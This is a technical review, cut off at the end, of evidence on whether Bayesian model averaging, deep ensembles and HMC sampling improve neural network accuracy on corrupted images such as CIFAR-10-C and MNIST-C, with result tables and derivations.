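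## The case that averaging over models improves accuracy on corrupted images

Supporters of averaging start from the fact that the training data do not determine a network's weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a Bayesian average that puts all the posterior probability on one point, the trained weights. This gives nearly the same predictions as the full average if the posterior has a sharp peak, or if all probable weights make the same predictions. They argue that neither is true of modern networks, because many different weights explain the training data well but disagree on some test images.

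Proponents of model averaging also answer the worry that some parameter settings with high posterior density generalise badly. They argue that a region's weight in the average depends on its density multiplied by its volume. Broad, flat regions of low loss fill far more of a space with millions of dimensions than narrow ones do, and they tend to contain varied networks that work well on test data. The average should therefore favour good networks automatically.

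Averaging over models can be expected to help on corrupted images, because training pushes networks to agree on clean photographs but does much less to make them agree on blurred or noisy ones. If the networks make different mistakes, averaging cancels some of them. It also lowers the confidence of predictions on which the networks disagree.

### How much averaging can cancel

Averaging the predictions of several networks removes only the errors that the networks do not share. Suppose five networks classify a blurred image of a frog. If three confidently predict "frog", one predicts "deer" and one predicts "bird", the averaged prediction will usually be "frog". If all five predict "bird", the averaged prediction will also be "bird".

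The Brier score makes this exact. It is the sum, over the ten classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Write $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$, $\bar p_k$ for the average over $M$ networks, and $t_k$ for the correct answer. Then

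$$\sum_k (\bar p_k - t_k)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k (p_{m,k} - t_k)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k (p_{m,k} - \bar p_k)^2$$

The left side is the Brier score of the averaged prediction. On the right, the first term is the mean score of the individual networks, and the second is the spread of their predictions around the average. The averaged prediction therefore never scores worse than the networks' mean score, and the improvement equals the spread.

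There is no such guarantee for accuracy. If two networks give a frog picture 0.55 for "frog" and 0.45 for "deer", and a third gives 0.05 and 0.95, the average is 0.38 for "frog" and 0.62 for "deer", which is wrong even though two of the three networks were right. Much of the evidence for averaging consists of Brier scores and log-likelihoods, which can improve while accuracy stays the same.

If the networks come from independent training runs, averaging $M$ of them gives an expected improvement of $(1 - 1/M)V$, where $V$ is the variance of the predictions from run to run. Five networks therefore give 80% of the possible improvement, ten give 90% and fifty give 98%.

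### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues supplied the best-known evidence. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with random crops and flips, then tested them on 80 corrupted test sets, covering 16 corruption types at five severities. They compared a single network with ensembles of ten, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that treat only the last layer as uncertain. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's class scores by a constant chosen on clean images. Dropout and variational inference averaged 128 predictions per image. The researchers tuned each method for log-likelihood on held-out clean images, so none had an advantage from seeing corrupted ones.

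The ensembles had the highest accuracy under corruption. Ovadia and colleagues published the accuracies as box plots, without a table of numbers. Their tables do give the quartiles of the Brier score over the 80 corrupted test sets, where lower is better:

| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
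| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 |
| Variational inference | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.259 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.246 | 0.431 | 0.732 |

The ensemble does best in every column, and its median is 30% below the single network's. Variational inference is slightly worse than a single network at the 25th percentile, where the corruptions do little damage, but second only to the ensemble at the 75th. Averaging over only the last layer barely helps.

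These scores depend on both accuracy and confidence. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by the same constant, which never changes the top-ranked class, so it has exactly the same accuracy as the single network. Yet it lowers the median from 0.425 to 0.392 by changing confidence alone. Some of the ensemble's larger improvement may also come from lower confidence, although the box plots show that accuracy rose too.

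Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks. Larger ensembles kept improving, but five members gave most of the gain, roughly as the $(1 - 1/M)$ rule predicts. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the standard ones at medium and strong corruption, so the ensemble's extra parameters alone do not seem to explain its lead.

The ranking of the other methods was less stable. On ImageNet the ensemble was again best, but dropout had a worse median Brier score than a single network (0.754 against 0.733). On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best Brier score under strong shifts. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the computation and storage of one.

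### A rerun in 2026

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) report accuracy figures from an experiment with the same design in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* They trained ResNet-18 networks for 75 epochs with five random seeds and tested them on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. They included BatchEnsemble, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less memory and computation because all members share one set of weights, and each member only rescales the rows and columns of every weight matrix. They also measured how much the members' class probabilities differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

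| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at severity 5 | Divergence, clean | Divergence, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 57.5 | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 57.8 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 54.7 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The deep ensemble was 1.7 points more accurate than the single network at severity 5, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Its members disagreed almost five times as much on the corrupted images as on the clean ones. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and it was no more accurate than a single network. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members had almost the same weights and made almost the same predictions. This fits the argument well, because averaging nearly identical predictions should not improve accuracy.

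Two results fit less well. First, dropout matched the ensemble's accuracy at severity 5 with half the disagreement. Dropout also changes how the network trains, so part of its gain may not come from averaging. Second, the ensemble removed a smaller share of errors on corrupted images than on clean ones. It cut the error rate from 5.9% to 4.8% on clean images, almost a fifth fewer mistakes, but only from 44.2% to 42.5% at severity 5, or 4% fewer. The members disagreed more on the corrupted images, but they apparently shared many of their errors there.

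The effect on confidence was larger. The negative log-likelihood, which penalises a network heavily for giving the true class a very low probability, fell by a third at severity 5, from 2.55 to 1.68.

The gain in accuracy also varies considerably between experiments. In the experiment by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, the ensemble of 50 networks beat a single network by 6 percentage points on corrupted images, averaged over all severities. But the single networks reached only 83.4% accuracy on clean images, so they had more room to improve.

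### Deep ensembles as Bayesian averages

Ovadia and colleagues classed deep ensembles as non-Bayesian. Under that classification, their results count against Bayesian averaging, because deep ensembles outperformed the Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the results support Bayesian averaging, because a deep ensemble is itself an approximation to the Bayesian average, and often a better one than the methods called Bayesian.

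The argument is that the goal is to compute the average prediction, not to describe the whole posterior. This average is an integral over weight settings, and a good estimate needs settings whose predictions differ. If two settings both fit the data well but give nearly the same predictions everywhere, the second adds almost nothing to the estimate. Independent training runs end in different basins (separate regions of low loss), so each run is likely to add different predictions.

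They also distinguish deep ensembles from ensembles that combine models to express something no single model could. A Bayesian average assumes that one setting of the weights is right, and averages only because the data are not enough to determine which one. With more data, the posterior concentrates and the average becomes a single model. This doesn't happen to an ensemble that combines different kinds of model, but it should happen to a deep ensemble, because its members are all MAP solutions for the same network and the same data.

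Wilson and Izmailov tested the claim on a problem small enough to solve almost exactly. They fitted a network with three hidden layers of ten units to 120 data points and treated the combined output of ten long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains as the true Bayesian average. They then compared the predictions of a deep ensemble and of variational inference with that average. The ensemble's predictions quickly got closer to it as they added networks, up to 50. Variational inference hardly improved with more samples, and its predictions were far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data.

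In this check, HMC and variational inference used a prior variance of 0.1, while the ensemble needed a variance of 100 to avoid degenerate solutions. The ensemble therefore came close to the Bayesian average for one prior while training under another, which weakens the check. The test also fitted a curve to points with two input features, so it provides little evidence about corrupted photographs.

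*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) gives the Bayesian reading a more formal basis by showing that a deep ensemble is equivalent to a Bayesian neural network whose prior is learned from the data. The learned prior is the one that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood of the training data over weights drawn from the prior. If the prior can take any form, the best choice puts all its probability on weight settings that fit the data as well as possible. These settings all have the same likelihood, so the posterior is identical to the prior. If an ensemble's members are such settings, averaging their predictions is exact Bayesian averaging for that prior.

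This result supports calling deep ensembles "Bayesian", but it depends on the learned prior. Most experiments with Bayesian networks fix a Gaussian prior before training, which leads to a different posterior. A deep ensemble that is a sound Bayesian average under the learned prior can therefore be a poor approximation under the Gaussian one.

### New basins or more samples from one basin

The argument that separate training runs help more than extra samples around one solution rests largely on measurements in *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019). The paper defines the disagreement between two networks as the share of test images that they classify differently. It divides this share by one network's error rate, because a less accurate network differs more from others by chance.

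*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* studies three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Further samples were drawn around each trained network by dropout, from a Gaussian with independent weights, from a Gaussian with a simplified covariance, and along random directions in weight space. The samples' predictions stayed close to the original network's, even when their weights were far from it. Networks trained from different random starts had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed much more at the same accuracy. This difference in disagreement was larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

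*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) reports the effect on accuracy for CIFAR-100 and its corrupted counterpart, not CIFAR-10-C. It is a later version of the paper on tubular Riemannian Laplace approximations. Its method, TRL, starts from one trained network, builds a path of nearby weight settings meant to keep the loss low, and adds Gaussian noise around points on the path, in the directions to which the predictions are most sensitive. The corrupted accuracies in the table are averages over 19 corruption types and all five severities.

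| Method | Source of the averaged networks | Clean CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | no averaging | 74.3 | 47.1 |
| SWAG, independent weights | one training run | 74.4 | 47.3 |
| TRL | one training run | 74.4 | 47.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one training run | 74.2 | 47.5 |
| Deep ensemble | several training runs | 77.9 | 50.9 |

The methods that draw on one training run gained 0.2 to 0.4 points on corrupted images, which is no more than the variation between runs. The deep ensemble gained 3.8 points. David says that TRL averages within one basin and does not capture the variety of an ensemble.

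Some Bayesian methods can barely change accuracy, if at all. In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021) fit a Gaussian around a trained network for a small subset of its weights. Their closed-form prediction divides each class score by a factor that grows with the uncertainty about that score. They note that this leaves the boundaries between classes exactly where the single network put them. That is strictly true only when the uncertainty is equal for all classes; otherwise, two nearly tied scores can swap order. The method mainly adjusts confidence, so there is little reason to expect it to improve accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

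### MultiSWAG

Wilson and Izmailov wanted both sources of variety, several basins and several samples from each. MultiSWAG gets both by combining the Gaussians that SWAG fits to $K$ independent training runs. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes the combination as a mixture of Gaussians with equal weights:

$$q(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}(w;\, \hat w_k, \hat\Sigma_k)$$

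Here $\hat w_k$ and $\hat\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of the weights from run $k$. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so ten runs gave 200 networks to average. Training takes as long as for a deep ensemble of ten networks, but each prediction takes twenty times as much computation.

The MultiSWAG experiments followed the design of Ovadia and colleagues with a slightly different 20-layer ResNet and, again, 16 corruption types at five severities. Gaussian blur replaced frost because of trouble generating the frost images. On Gaussian blur, MultiSWAG had a better log-likelihood than deep ensembles at every severity with only a few training runs, and it kept a clear lead at high severities even with many runs. The trends were similar for the noise, weather and digital corruptions. With ten runs for every method, MultiSWAG's lead in log-likelihood and calibration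 was largest at the higher severities.

Wilson and Izmailov emphasise log-likelihood, however, and give accuracy only as box plots, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better accuracy. Log-likelihood can improve while accuracy stays the same. In David's experiment, temperature scaling lowered a single network's negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-100-C from 2.78 to 2.39 without changing any predicted class.

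A short calculation shows when extra samples within a basin should help. Split the variance of the predictions into a part between basins, $V_b$, and a part within them, $V_w$. With $K$ basins and $S$ samples from each, and samples that are equally good on average, the expected improvement in Brier score over a single sample is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)V_b + \left(1 - \frac{1}{KS}\right)V_w$$

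With one basin, the first term is zero no matter how many samples there are. With ten basins, one sample from each gives 90% of both terms. Taking 20 samples from each raises the second term to 99.5% of $V_w$ but doesn't change the first. Extra samples within basins should therefore matter most when there are few training runs, as Wilson and Izmailov saw at mild corruption.

The calculation does not explain why MultiSWAG kept its lead at strong corruption with many runs. One possible reason is that the individual networks it averages are better. Wilson and Izmailov also tested MultiSWA, which uses a single network per basin, with the mean weights $\hat w_k$ from each run. It outperformed deep ensembles with the same amount of compute for training and prediction. At least part of MultiSWAG's advantage therefore comes from averaging weights late in training rather than from sampling around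 each solution.

Holodnak and Wollaber, in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, directly tested the value of sampling within basins. They trained ensembles of one to sixteen networks on CIFAR-10 with three architectures (VGG13, ResNet20 and DenseNet40) and repeated each experiment five times. They then explored around each solution in three ways: keeping the weights from each of the last ten epochs of training at a small constant learning rate, applying variational inference to the last layer, and sampling the last layer with a Monte Carlo method.

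Adding separately trained networks improved the Brier score in every case. Exploring around each network added little or nothing, except that last-layer sampling helped on ResNet20. The extra epochs at a constant learning rate helped on ResNet20 and DenseNet40, but keeping only the final weights worked as well as keeping all ten sets, which agrees with the MultiSWA result. Holodnak and Wollaber conclude only that these simple methods failed to find varied networks within a basin, not that exploring one is useless. They also tested only clean images, whereas MultiSWAG's clearest gains were on strongly corrupted ones, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

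### Cheaper ensembles and newer samplers

Most work from 2025 tries to get the benefit of an ensemble with less computation. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) perturbs network weights with random noise to train the ensemble members faster. On CIFAR-10-C, its ensemble was more accurate than a single network at every severity, and its accuracy was close to a standard ensemble's. Its calibration on clean images improved less and remained much worse than the standard ensemble's.

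*Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) uses sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves a population of weight settings step by step towards the posterior. Starting from networks trained with SGD, the sampler improved accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Deep ensembles of five networks still had the best accuracy and log-likelihood, but the sampler was better calibrated. These tests did not include corrupted images.

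The October 2026 transformers of Mahfoozi and colleagues are harder to classify because they average over random attention outputs rather than posterior samples of all the weights. They also replace the usual attention formula, so their mixed results on CIFAR-10-C do not isolate the effect of averaging.

### The missing test of the posterior

None of the methods behind these gains samples the posterior of an image network accurately. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues applied variational inference to only one layer in each residual branch, the stack of layers that a shortcut skips. They also removed batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, and learned the width of the prior from the data. A deep ensemble gives every training run the same weight, whatever the posterior probability of its basin. MultiSWAG also weights its Gaussians equally, and their shape depends on the path SGD took.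 The experiments are good evidence that averaging varied, well-trained networks helps, but they cannot show that weighting networks by their posterior probability does.

If deep ensembles work because they approximate the Bayesian average, as Wilson and Izmailov argue, then a more accurate approximation should do at least as well on corrupted images. In 2020 Wilson and Izmailov had near-exact samples only for their small regression problem. A year later both helped run HMC on a CIFAR-10 network, and HMC scored six points below the deep ensemble on corrupted images.

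## The case that accurate posterior sampling lowers accuracy on corrupted images

That six-point gap is the main evidence for the opposite position, that averaging lowers accuracy on corrupted images when the samples come close to the true posterior. On this view, Bayesian methods that take less compute do well on CIFAR-10-C partly because they approximate the posterior poorly. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues themselves wrote that a Bayesian method's gains on corrupted images may be a sign of poor approximation.

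### The HMC experiment

They chose a network whose posterior HMC could sample, a 20-layer ResNet with filter response normalisation, which rescales an image's internal signals using that image alone. The more common batch normalisation uses statistics from the whole batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others and the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per image. They also used a smooth activation function, because HMC accepts more of its proposed moves when the posterior density is smooth.

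All methods trained on the same 40,960 of the 50,000 images, which gave each of the 512 processors exactly 80. None used data augmentation, and the researchers tuned each method for accuracy on clean validation images.

The 70,248 gradient steps behind each HMC sample follow from a rule about how far the particle should travel. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, the particle would swing back and forth like a weight on a spring. After a quarter of a swing, its new position would depend only on the random push and not on where it started, so the new sample would be independent of the old one. A quarter swing takes a time of $\pi\alpha/2$. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size $\Delta$ of $10^{-5}$, the number of steps is

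$$\frac{\pi\alpha}{2\Delta} = \frac{\pi\sqrt{1/5}}{2 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 70{,}248$$

The real posterior is not round, but for most weights its spread was close to the prior's, which supports the rule. Shorter trajectories also gave lower accuracy. HMC took 60 million epochs, compared with 500 for a single SGD network, 25,000 for the ensemble of 50, and 50,000 for SGLD.

### Results by severity and corruption type

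HMC had the best clean accuracy of the main methods but lost that lead as the corruption grew stronger. At high severities, a single SGD network was more accurate than the average of 720 HMC samples. Since the two have almost the same accuracy averaged over all severities, HMC must have been ahead at some of the milder ones.

The most striking case is pixelation at severity 5, where people can still recognise the pictures. The single network classified 69% of them correctly and HMC only 44%, although HMC was more than 5 points more accurate on clean images. This is one of 80 corrupted test sets, so the 25-point loss lowers HMC's average over the whole benchmark by only about 0.3 points.

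HMC did poorly on most of the 16 corruption types and was weakest on noise and blur. SGLD was the most robust method on average. At severity 5, HMC's log-likelihood was also slightly worse on average than the single network's, so better confidence estimates did not make up for its lower accuracy.

A smaller experiment helps separate the quality of the samples from the effect of averaging them. The researchers trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST handwritten digits and added Gaussian noise to the test images. At a noise level of 3, the SGD network was right almost 60% of the time and an individual HMC sample only about 20%. They attribute this to HMC drawing weights that fit the training data less closely than an SGD solution does. Averaging more than makes up for the weaker individual networks on clean images, but the average still lost accuracy much faster than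 SGD as noise increased.

### Whether closeness to HMC lowers robustness

If accurate sampling reduces robustness, then among methods that need less computation than HMC, those closest to it should be the least robust. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared each method's predictions with HMC's on both clean and corrupted images. In the table, the HMC row compares one chain with the average of the other two.

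| Method | Agreement with HMC, clean | Agreement with HMC, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.133 | 70.9% |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 92.7% | 80.9% | 0.194 | 76.4% |
| SGHMC, cyclical and rescaled | 91.0% | 79.7% | 0.205 | 73.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.220 | 77.0% |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 79.0% | 0.203 | 78.2% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 78.0% | 0.214 | 78.8% |
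| Variational inference | 88.8% | 75.5% | 0.245 | 75.4% |
| Single SGD network | 85.5% | 72.0% | 0.334 | 71.0% |

Of the four stochastic-gradient samplers, the two cyclical ones agree most with HMC on corrupted images and are the least accurate on those images. The researchers see this as further evidence that a more faithful approximation of the posterior can be less robust.

The pattern doesn't hold across the whole table. Variational inference and the single SGD network are furthest from HMC, but they are also less accurate than SGLD. As agreement with HMC increases, accuracy rises up to SGLD and then tends to fall.

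Measuring agreement on the corrupted images is also partly circular. A method that matched HMC's choice on every image would have HMC's accuracy, 70.9%, so moving closer to HMC must eventually lower a more accurate method's accuracy. Agreement on clean images avoids this problem, but samplers that agree more with HMC there do not always have lower corrupted accuracy. The cyclical and rescaled sampler agrees least with HMC on clean images, yet it has the lowest corrupted accuracy of the four. The other three follow the expected order, but three methods are weak evidence of a trend. HMC's own result is better evidence than the comparison among the four samplers.

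### The second study

Izmailov and Wilson, with Nicholson and another new co-author, then looked for the same effect in smaller networks, where HMC takes less computation. They used a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers for CIFAR-10, and both a similar network and a fully connected one for MNIST. For each setting, they ran a single HMC chain of 100 iterations and discarded the first 10. They tried a Gaussian prior and a Laplace prior, which allows a few large weights more readily. The baselines were a MAP solution and a deep ensemble of ten.

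They tested the CIFAR-10 network at severity 4 on 18 corruption types, all those in the extended set except zoom blur, according to the conference version. With either prior, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on clean images but less accurate than even the single MAP network on most corruptions, including all four types of noise.

The researchers also applied the CIFAR-10 network to STL-10, a separate photograph dataset that shares nine of the ten classes. The Bayesian average beat the MAP network but remained well behind the deep ensemble. Accurate averaging therefore does not always hurt when the inputs change, even for the same network.

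On CIFAR-10-C, HMC had better log-likelihood and calibration than MAP on average, but it did much worse than the ensemble on both metrics under strong corruption. On impulse noise and pixelation at severity 5, HMC was also worse than MAP on both metrics.

MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST, provides the clearest comparison between an accurate and a crude approximation. These are accuracies for the fully connected network, with a Gaussian prior for HMC:

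| Test images | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Canny edges | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The three methods are within 0.6 points of each other on clean digits, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain the gaps on corrupted digits. HMC trails MAP by 27 points on Gaussian noise and 28 on brightness. Variational inference, the cruder approximation, does at least as well as HMC on every corruption and far better on noise, brightness and stripes. These results are stronger evidence than those from the CIFAR-10 samplers for a link between more accurate posterior approximation and lower accuracy on corrupted images.

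The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the type of corruption. For the convolutional network on MNIST, HMC with a Laplace prior fell to the level of random guessing on brightness and fog, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90%. HMC was most competitive on sheared, scaled, rotated and shifted digits. The authors attribute this difference to weights that the training data leave undetermined.

### Did the chains converge?

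The argument depends on HMC having come close to the true posterior. Otherwise, HMC's poor results might come from an incomplete search.

Averaging more than 90 samples would not close the 28-point gap on brightness. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the effect of sample count on MNIST-C by averaging up to 1,200 samples for the fully connected network. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 85.3% with 10 samples to 90.7% with 100 and 91.3% with 1,200. Between 100 and 1,200 samples, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 23.4% on brightness and from 34.8% to 38.0% on stripes, which were the slowest to settle. However, this test cannot reveal parts of the posterior that the sampler never visits.

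The three ResNet chains matched well in their predictions on clean images, though not in all their weights. Clean accuracy stopped rising after about 50 discarded samples, and two or three chains did only slightly better than one for the same total computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues therefore saw no evidence that the predictions had failed to converge.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the check on corrupted images, using the same HMC samples, which Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had released. Sharma and colleagues averaged the predictions within each chain and counted the images on which all three chains predicted the same class. The chains agreed on 90% of clean test images but on fewer than 60% of images with some corruptions.

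To test how much of the disagreement between chains came from the limited number of samples, they built artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of images for every corruption, so the real chains differed far more than chance variation within one chain would suggest. Resampling treats the samples as independent, so it understates the variation if successive samples resemble each other. But strong resemblance between samples would mean that the chain was moving slowly through the posterior.

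At severity 5, the chains also differed in accuracy by up to 8 points on some corruptions, and the second chain was less accurate than the other two on every corruption. Sharma and colleagues conclude that even this run does not faithfully represent the posterior's predictions.

This weakens the claim that the *true* posterior average does badly on corrupted images, at least for this network. But the measured loss remains. An 8-point difference between chains is much smaller than the 25-point loss on pixelation, and the average gap to the deep ensemble is much larger than the variation between HMC runs.

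The direction of the remaining error is harder to judge. Because the chains disagree this often, an average over dozens of them could be noticeably more accurate than any single chain, as happens with separately trained networks. Three chains are too few to measure the gain.

### Does the lack of augmentation matter?

Both studies trained without augmentation, which weakens the ordinary networks. But within each study every method trained on the same images, so the missing augmentation cannot by itself explain why HMC trails SGLD or the ensemble, though it might change the size of the gap.

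Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation only on clean images, using a stochastic-gradient sampler instead of HMC. For the ResNet with filter response normalisation, augmentation raised the accuracy of the ordinary posterior average from 84.3% to 85.5%. With a posterior temperature of 0.1, which concentrates samples on the best-fitting weights, augmentation raised accuracy from 80.8% to 89.6%.

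Methods that concentrate on well-fitting weights, as ordinary training does, may therefore gain more from augmentation than an accurate posterior average does. If that also holds for corrupted images, augmentation would widen HMC's deficit. It could also narrow the deficit, since crops and flips might constrain some of the weights that cause it. Comparing the methods with augmentation would settle this, but HMC would first need a likelihood that treats altered copies of an image sensibly.

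### Reruns and newer samplers

The second study partially replicates the earlier one with new chains and different networks, but two of its four authors worked on both. Other researchers have mostly reused the original chains, as Sharma and colleagues did in their reanalysis. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) trains ensembles of networks that randomly drop some of their parts, and sets the drop rates to match the released HMC samples instead of to maximise accuracy. Any error in the original chains carries over into such comparisons.

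Some independent support comes from regression. Sharma and colleagues ran HMC with eight chains on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, sampling a growing share of the weights and fixing the others at their trained values. As they sampled more weights, performance on ordinary test data improved and then levelled off. On test data from a range of inputs left out of training, it improved at first and then got worse, which fits the claim that full posterior averaging can hurt away from the training data. For two of the three datasets, though, they gave the training data six or eight times its normal weight in the posterior, so those runs did not sample the standard posterior.

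Repeating the ResNet experiment is unattractive because it takes so much computation. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites that experiment's 60 million epochs when discussing HMC as the "gold standard" of sampling, and averages only eight posterior samples for its own test accuracies. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields, 2025) reduces the computation by running variational inference on the full network before HMC. The method handles networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters, while a ResNet-18 has 11.2 million.

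*Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) runs many short HMC chains in parallel and reaches about 90.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, slightly above the original HMC run's 89.6%. But its chains take one step per proposed move, compared with 70,248 in the original, so each move covers far less of the posterior. High clean accuracy also doesn't show that a sampler will do well on corrupted images, since the original HMC run had the highest clean accuracy in its own comparison but did poorly on corrupted images.

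## Why weights that the training data leave free harm averaged predictions

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute HMC's weakness on noisy images to the posterior itself, so a better sampler would not remove it. Some combinations of a network's weights have no effect on its output for any training image. The training data therefore cannot determine these combinations, and their values in posterior samples are random draws from the prior. These random values do no harm on clean test images, but they can disturb the prediction when an image is corrupted.

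### A pixel that is always black

In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black, with value 0, in every training image. Take one such pixel $i$ and the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects it to neuron $j$ in the first layer of a fully connected network. The neuron computes

$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x^i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

where $x^i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\phi$ is the activation function. Because $x^i = 0$ throughout training, the product $x^i w_{ij}$ is zero for any value of the weight, and the likelihood of the training data does not depend on $w_{ij}$. Write $W'$ for all the other weights. If the prior makes $w_{ij}$ independent of $W'$, Bayes' rule gives

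$$p(w_{ij}, W' \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid W')\, p(W')}{Z}\; p(w_{ij})$$

where $Z$ is a constant. The fraction does not contain $w_{ij}$, so the posterior of this weight is exactly its prior. The argument works for a Gaussian prior, a Laplace prior or any other prior that treats the weight as independent.

A MAP solution maximises the same product, so it sets $w_{ij}$ to the value where $p(w_{ij})$ peaks, which is zero for the usual priors. During training, the likelihood does not affect this weight, and weight decay steadily shrinks it. Izmailov and colleagues displayed one neuron's first-layer weights as a 28 by 28 image. The MAP weights showed a clear structure with values near zero at the border, while a posterior sample looked like random speckle.

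A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image, and a corruption changes each of them by 0.5, up or down. With a prior variance of 0.2, the value used in the CIFAR-10 ResNet experiment, each pixel adds a random term with variance $0.5^2 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ to the neuron's input. Together they add

$$100 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 5$$

which is a standard deviation of about 2.24. Suppose the neuron's input was exactly zero on the clean image, and that it uses the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its output was zero before the corruption. Averaged over posterior samples, it is now

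$$\frac{\sqrt{5}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.89$$

The MAP weights for these pixels are zero, so the same corruption adds nothing to the MAP network's neuron.

The disturbance also affects neurons with a clear signal. In about 19% of the sampled networks, it switches off a neuron whose clean input was 2, and it switches on a neuron whose clean input was −2 at the same rate.

The effect depends on the prior and on the strength of the corruption. Izmailov and colleagues chose a Gaussian prior with variance 1/100 for their MNIST networks. With that prior, a disturbance of 0.5 per pixel adds a variance of only 0.25, and the average output rises to 0.20. But their Gaussian noise test used a standard deviation of 3, which adds a variance of about $100 \times 9 \times 0.01 = 9$ and raises the average output to about 1.2.

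### Why averaging does not cancel the disturbance

In a linear model, averaging over many samples removes the effect of the random weights on the mean prediction, because these weights have a mean of zero. In Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian and its mean is also its peak, so the averaged prediction equals the MAP prediction on any input. If a test input leaves the region of the training data by a vector $v$, the free weights add a random term $w^\top v$ with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2 \lVert v \rVert^2$, where $\alpha^2$ is the prior variance. This term makes the prediction more uncertain, as it should be far from the data, but does not change its mean.

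Nonlinear activations prevent this cancellation. ReLU cuts off the negative disturbances and keeps the positive ones, so the average output rises. The ResNet that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled with HMC used Swish, a smooth function close to ReLU. Swish's average output also rises, from 0 to about 0.7 with the variance of 5 from the worked example.

Bayesian model averaging also happens too late to help, because it combines the sampled networks' predictions only after each network has passed its own disturbed signals through all its layers.

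Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove what happens when one formerly black pixel takes a very large value $c$. The class scores of a sampled network are then roughly $c$ times a vector that depends only on its weights, plus a bounded remainder. Beyond some value of $c$, the network therefore predicts a class determined by its random weights, whatever else the image shows. An average of such networks gives nearly the same probabilities for every image, which means about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

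The proof requires activations that scale in proportion to a positive input, as ReLU does, and requires the other weights to stay within a fixed bound. A Gaussian prior has no such bound, so the result strictly covers only a truncated Gaussian. The result also concerns very large disturbances and cannot be used to predict how much a moderate corruption will reduce accuracy.

### Any linear dependence among the inputs

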